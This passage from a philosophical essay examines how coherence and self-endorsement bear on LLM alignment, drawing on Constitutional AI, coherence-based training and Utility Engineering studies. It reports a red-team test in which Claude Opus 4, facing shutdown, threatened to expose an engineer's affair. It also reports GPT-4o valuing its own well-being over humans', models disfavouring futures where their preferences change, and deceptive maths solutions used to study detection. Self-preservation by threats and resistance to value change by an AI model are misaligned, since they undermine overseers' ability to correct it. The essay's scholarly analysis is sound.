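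Anyone whose selfish side the AI leaves out has little ground for complaint, since that side would have done the same to others. The AI also leaves it out after people have learned the facts, so the 900 would no longer mistake the minority for murderers. But only the contributors have a veto. If they were all like the 100, they could approve the burning at the first vote, and the AI would never reach the stage where it excludes cruelty.

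A designer could also count everyone's wishes but add a right not to be harmed for other people's satisfaction. Yudkowsky would not write even a short bill of rights into the starting procedure. He expects people's extrapolated wishes to produce one, and says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. But if he is wrong about what people would want, the minority in the valley would have no such right when the AI counted the votes.

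## What a language model's coherence and self-endorsement show

Nobody has built an AI that works out what everyone would want on reflection. The systems people use today are language models, which learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. Their developers then give them values in a second round of training. They collect people's judgements about particular replies, write down general principles, and adjust the model until its replies fit both. The finished model may answer moral questions very consistently, and it may reply that it agrees with its principles when asked. This consistency and agreement look like signs that the developers chose good values.

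### Training as a search for equilibrium

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers have arrived at something like wide reflective equilibrium without setting out to. His main example is Constitutional AI, a method used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies. An AI judge then uses the same principles to choose the better reply in each pair, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of reply the judge chooses.

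The table gives Brophy's counterpart for each part of the method.

| Part of reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training a language model |
| --- | --- |
| Initial judgements | The web pages, books and code the model first learns from |
| Considered judgements | People's rankings of replies, and examples of good replies chosen by hand |
| Principles | The constitution, and the general patterns in the trained model's behaviour |
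| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, science, evidence about the effects of AI, and the constitution again |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of training, testing and correction |

Developers also use red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly. Brophy compares the bad behaviour they find to counterexamples in moral philosophy. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, the model Claude Opus 4 received messages implying that it would soon be shut down, and in some runs it threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair.

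When Anna found counterexamples to her views about lying, she revised her principle once and her judgements once. Developers mostly revise the model and leave the principles alone, which is Brophy's main complaint about current training. The model may come to apply a principle differently, but nothing it does can show that the principle was wrong. Brophy suggests software that scores how well a model's replies, its principles and the background theories agree. If a conflict persisted, people would review the model's constitution. He would also like more of the public to help write it.

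Revising in both directions is closer to what Rawls had in mind, but isn't clearly safer than keeping the constitution fixed. Suppose a company in Oskar's country writes a constitution that includes equal treatment, and hires local people to rank replies. They consistently prefer replies that excuse employers for not paying the minority. Brophy's software would report a persistent conflict, and the reviewers, who went to the same schools as the people ranking the replies, might resolve it by deleting the principle. A fixed constitution would have protected the minority in this case, but it would have done the harm if the company had written the prejudice into the constitution and hired decent people to rank replies.

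Brophy considers the objection that biased feedback or biased principles will lead to badly justified values. He proposes filtering the judgements more carefully and testing them against a wide range of background theories, including research on bias, studies of other cultures and criticism from different ethical traditions. This should help with some errors. For example, if a study found that people ranking replies favour whichever they read first, the company could show every pair in both orders. But from a study of other cultures, the company can learn only that people elsewhere would pay the minority. Someone still has to decide which culture is right, and a company that trusts its own people will conclude that the other culture is wrong.

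The test is weaker still if the constitution supplies both the principle and part of the background theory behind it. Daniels required background theories to have some support of their own, and agreement between two claims from the same source provides none. Brophy acknowledges that developers write the constitution and that it lacks the independent support of a scientific theory.

Brophy also grants that a language model may have no beliefs to bring into equilibrium, and that the developers do the real reflecting. If he is right, the developers' reasoning has to justify the model's values, and the consistency of its replies is mainly evidence that the training worked. He hopes that a good procedure will give its results some justification beyond people liking the replies. Kelly and McGrath's objection applies here too, since a company could start from judgements that nobody had good reason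 to hold and then follow the procedure faultlessly.

### Training a model on its own most coherent answers

Some researchers have gone further and removed people's judgements from part of the process, because they want to train models on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used coherence instead as the source of correct answers.

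Their method starts with a list of claims that nobody has marked as true or false, and a model that has learned only to predict text. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled claims. P(D) is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the weight of P(D) relative to I(D). The search begins with about eight random labels and then adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

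Wen and colleagues tried this on Meta's openly available Llama models. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct, spot false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, say which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. They chose the last task because models are much better at it than people, not because they wanted models to do it. The table compares models trained on labels from different sources.

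| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | The model's own most coherent labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except in the third task, where one person labelled each pair of replies. Without this training, the Llama models scored about 48% on the maths task, 60% on misconceptions and 50% on replies. The researchers were suspicious of such good results, so they copied the questions into a new file without the answers and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

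Consistency alone achieved much less. An earlier method, which searches inside a model for any pattern that satisfies simple logical rules, reached 67% on the maths task, 63% on misconceptions and 53% on replies. The five people the researchers hired to guess the bloggers' gender never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time. Most of the improvement came from looking for labels that support one another, which philosophers require for coherence in addition to consistency. But the search still needs the check for contradictions. Without it, the search almost always gave every claim in the replies task the same label, which made each label easy to predict from the rest.

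The method also recovered from bad initial labels. When Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong, accuracy on misconceptions fell only moderately, because the search corrected the early mistakes as it went on. This doesn't show that reflective equilibrium would do the same for someone with distorted values, because the handful of labels was a small part of what the search started from. The model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people state facts correctly, and the search assessed every label using what the model had learned from it. Oskar has nothing similar to correct him, because his other judgements come from the same upbringing as the bad ones.

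Another of their experiments shows that the method depends on what the model has already learned. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". They asked the model which poem was better and counted the one with "sun" as correct. The method did no better than guessing. The model had learned a standard for good poems, but not this person's, and making the labels more coherent could not supply it.

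The same limit matters more when the word is "fair" instead of "good". A model that had read only the newspapers of Oskar's country would have learned to use "fair wage" as Oskar's neighbours do. Its most coherent labels would describe the neighbours' idea of fairness, and the neighbours would call those labels accurate. In the task about replies, the "correct" answer was the one most of four people had chosen. Matching their choices makes sense if the aim is to give users replies they like, but it can't reveal that the four are wrong. The answers to the maths problems, by contrast, do not depend on what anyone thinks.

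Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They generated labels for 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on those labels, and used its scores to train the assistant. A second assistant learned from human labels made to Anthropic's usual standard. The two did equally well on average, with the first scoring higher on chat and safety and the second on maths and coding. But another Anthropic scoring model graded the assistants, so the higher safety score reflects agreement between Anthropic models about which replies are safe.

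The researchers expect people to keep writing the constitution, while the method determines which replies follow it best. They think people must still check that the model interprets the constitution as its writers intended.

### When coherence favours the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a whole set of answers as the probability that a model gives to the set, taking the answers one after another:

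χ = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

The result is always zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more coherent the answers are. Its size is the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities, so more coherent answers can be compressed into fewer bits.

The most coherent set of answers does not always contain the most popular answer to each question. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest divide equally between mustard and some other sauce on their burgers, and between ketchup and some other sauce on their chips. Mayonnaise is therefore the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because it has a probability of 0.3 and every other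 pair has at most 0.175.

The same result is more worrying when the answers are moral views instead of sauces. Imagine a model that has learned exactly how people in some country answer ten questions about a minority. Three in ten people give the cruel answer to every question. Each of the other seven has an independent 10% chance of giving the cruel answer to any question, and otherwise gives the decent one. On every question, 63% of the population gives the decent answer. Yet only about 24% give the decent answer to all ten (0.7 × 0.9¹⁰), compared with the 30% who give ten cruel ones. The cruel set is therefore the most coherent of all 1,024 possible sets. A method that maximised coherence would choose it, because the people who always give cruel answers are more consistent than the mostly decent people.

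Qiu and colleagues found something like this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 16 questions, 12 about science and four from people in distress. They repeatedly replaced each answer with a new one that the model produced after seeing the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the style of the science answers drifted towards that of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers say they picked the clearest of three such experiments and that the other two showed the same trend less consistently.

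Coherence did better on questions with right answers. The researchers gave a small Llama model 100 school maths problems and let it replace its answers over 40 rounds, using some of its current answers as examples each time. Averaged over 100 repetitions, accuracy rose from 24.86% to 35.58%, without anyone telling the model which answers were right. The gain was largest when the model replaced three quarters of its answers each round, and only about three percentage points when it replaced 15%. Accuracy on new problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The researchers had to mix in answers based on the model's initial state, because otherwise it sometimes settled early on a narrow set of coherent but wrong answers.

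The researchers also tested whether coherence could expose deception. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to difficult maths problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A far smaller model judged the deceptive solutions more plausible when it saw each solution alone. But the honest solutions became easier to predict by a larger margin when the model also saw solutions to related problems. A liar has to avoid true statements that would expose the lie, so deceptive solutions to related problems fit together less well than honest ones.

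Qiu and colleagues conclude that giving many related answers that are plausible together amounts to being truthful. This may be nearly right for mathematics, where truths are closely connected and the model judging plausibility was trained on many of them. It is wrong about Jonathan Edwards, whose views on hell fitted together very well without being true. A small model trained only on sermons like his would have assigned a low probability to a plea for the damned.

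Their formal results make the condition explicit. Suppose we know the correct answers to N questions from a larger set, and choose the set of answers that best combines accuracy on those N with coherence. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the proportion of all the answers that are correct is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where G is about twice the number of bits the model needs to write down the correct answers. If the model needs 100 bits and we have 10,000 known answers, we can be 95% sure of an accuracy of at least 80%. If the truth surprises the model more and takes 1,000 bits, the guarantee drops to 37%. The best starting model is therefore the one whose expectations are closest to the truth, and someone must also have labelled N of the questions correctly. If Oskar's teacher supplies the labels, the formula guarantees a certain amount of agreement with the teacher. For coherence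 with no labels at all, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture and an informal argument instead of a proof.

One study compared three kinds of starting model by checking whether better chatbots also gave more coherent answers. As the starting models grew, coherence became a better guide to chatbot quality if they had been trained only to predict text, but a worse one if they had also been trained to please users. Models with further training in reasoning fell in between. However, the study covered only eight chatbots and judged their quality by website visitors' votes for their answers.

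Qiu and colleagues consider whether their method might find a set of answers that is coherent but false. They reply that the starting model already makes most such sets improbable. The model need not answer every question correctly, they say, but the method may settle on a falsehood unless the truth as a whole is more coherent under the model than an average set of its answers. They are optimistic that such falsehoods come to light, and cite the defence of slavery, which they say people exposed by its conflict with new observations. But the observation they mention, the idea of universal human rights, is a moral principle, and George Fitzhugh removed the conflict by rejecting it.

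They also suggest starting with a model that has good values, so that cruel or deceitful behaviour would be hard for it to predict and would count as incoherent. This might work well, but it would work equally well for someone who started with a model that had bad values.

### Coherent preferences that nobody wanted

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied language models' preferences between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world. One was "You receive a pet parrot", and another described AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B", and presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for a single scale of value, or utility function, that would account for each model's choices.

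Such a scale fitted larger models better. In one test, the researchers checked whether a model's preferences went round in a circle, like those of the woman choosing between tea, coffee and cocoa. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

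No developer would have chosen some of these coherent preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan. They also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AIs above that of some people. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny that it values people of one country more than those of another. More encouragingly, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Greater coherence therefore came with better values in some respects and worse ones in others, as we would expect if coherence did not indicate which values are good.

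It is less certain that the models have values at all. The format has no option for answering that two lives matter equally or that the model has no preference. If a model always answers "A", averaging its answers over both orders makes it look indifferent, although the option it picks depends on the order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order influenced philosophers too, and averaging their answers would have hidden the effect without removing it. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's ranking from its internal activity. This suggests that the answers reflect something stable inside the model, but not that the model would act on them outside a questionnaire.

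The figure of ten lives for one also depends on a calculation. The researchers assumed that the value of N lives follows the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

and worked out how many lives in one country would have the same value as one life in another. Suppose that two countries have the same a, but that b is 0.23 higher for Japan. If a is 0.5, the model trades about 1.6 American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 0.1, it trades ten. A small a means that the model pays little attention to numbers, so a model that hardly distinguishes ten deaths from twenty can appear to value nationalities very unequally when it has only a slight preference between them. That would still be a defect, but a different one from thinking an American worth a tenth of a Japanese person.

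OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since then, so current models may not make the same trades. The point about coherence does not depend on the exact rates, though. If someone wrote the 500 outcomes on cards, shuffled them and ranked them in the order they came out, the ranking would contain no circular preferences, but it would be worthless as a guide to what matters.

### A model that approves of its own constitution

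Having consistent preferences is different from approving of one's values after examining them. Anthropic hopes, in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, that Claude can reach a kind of reflective equilibrium, finding on careful reflection that it endorses the core values the document describes. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes this endorsement, so it says it does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it got the values right, though it does want to know where Claude disagrees.

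Anthropic is right to be cautious about a model's endorsement of its constitution. Training on a constitution makes a model more likely to produce replies that fit it, and "Yes, I endorse these values" fits almost any constitution. The model may also give excellent reasons, because the document contains reasons and the training rewards replies that use them. If Anthropic had written a worse document and trained the model on it just as thoroughly, the model would probably have endorsed that one, with reasons taken from it.

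The developers can learn more from a model's objections than from its approval. Suppose a model approves of 98% of the sound passages in a document and 90% of the unsound ones, because training has made it agreeable. If a passage is equally likely to be sound or unsound, the model's approval raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 52%, while an objection lowers it to 17%. These figures are invented, but the difference will be large whenever a model approves of nearly everything and objects much more often to unsound passages than to sound ones. If it objects at random, or because users enjoy hearing an AI criticise its maker, its objections are no more informative than its approval.

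A model might also approve of its values simply because it judges by them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower, especially when the reversal affected a strong preference. The researchers do not claim that these models would resist retraining. Anyone who compares possible futures by her present values will tend to prefer those in which she keeps them, whatever they are. Caligula, for example, would dislike a future in which he had become kind, because he wanted people to suffer and fewer of them would.

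### Experiments that would tell us more

Developers could make endorsement more informative by training two copies of the same model on different documents and keeping the rest of the training the same. When honesty and kindness conflict, one document might put honesty first and the other kindness. The developers would then show both documents to each copy, without saying which was its own, and ask which was better and why.

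| What the two copies do | What probably explains it |
| --- | --- |
| Each prefers its own document | The training on that document |
| Both prefer the same document | Something the copies share, which might be good judgement or might be the text they first learned from |
| Both find the same fault in a document, including the copy trained on it | A real fault, or an expectation they learned before either document |

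The researchers would also have to vary the training text to separate the effect of good judgement from that of shared text. They could train one model from scratch on newspapers from Oskar's country and another on what the minority had written. If both then rejected a document that let employers leave the minority unpaid, shared training text would be a less convincing explanation. Comparing models from different companies would not replace this test, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of large models from different developers had become more alike, and they suspect this is because the models were trained on much the same text.

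One of their own experiments partly tests this. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, using census data to make it representative, and retrained a model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, and the new preferences carried over to questions outside the training data. Retraining can therefore give the same model different preferences. A full test would also ask the original and retrained models to reflect on both sets of preferences, and check whether each defended its own.

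In another experiment, researchers would plant mistakes in a document before training a model on it. One passage might make a false claim about medicine, another might contradict a passage elsewhere, and a third might contain a cruel rule consistent with the rest of the document, such as an instruction to ignore the interests of people who cannot read. After training, the researchers would ask the model to find whatever was wrong. If it praised all three passages, its approval of the other passages would be very weak evidence that they were right.

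A capable model might well find the false medical claim and the contradictory passages. Its developers wouldn't have to trust its answers, because they could look up the claim and compare the passages. The cruel rule is harder to identify, because no fact or contradiction shows that it is wrong. If the model produced the objection that people who cannot read suffer as much as anyone else, the developers would have to decide whether that was a good reason to remove the rule. Developers who had written such a rule in earnest might conclude that the training had failed and retrain the model until the objection disappeared.
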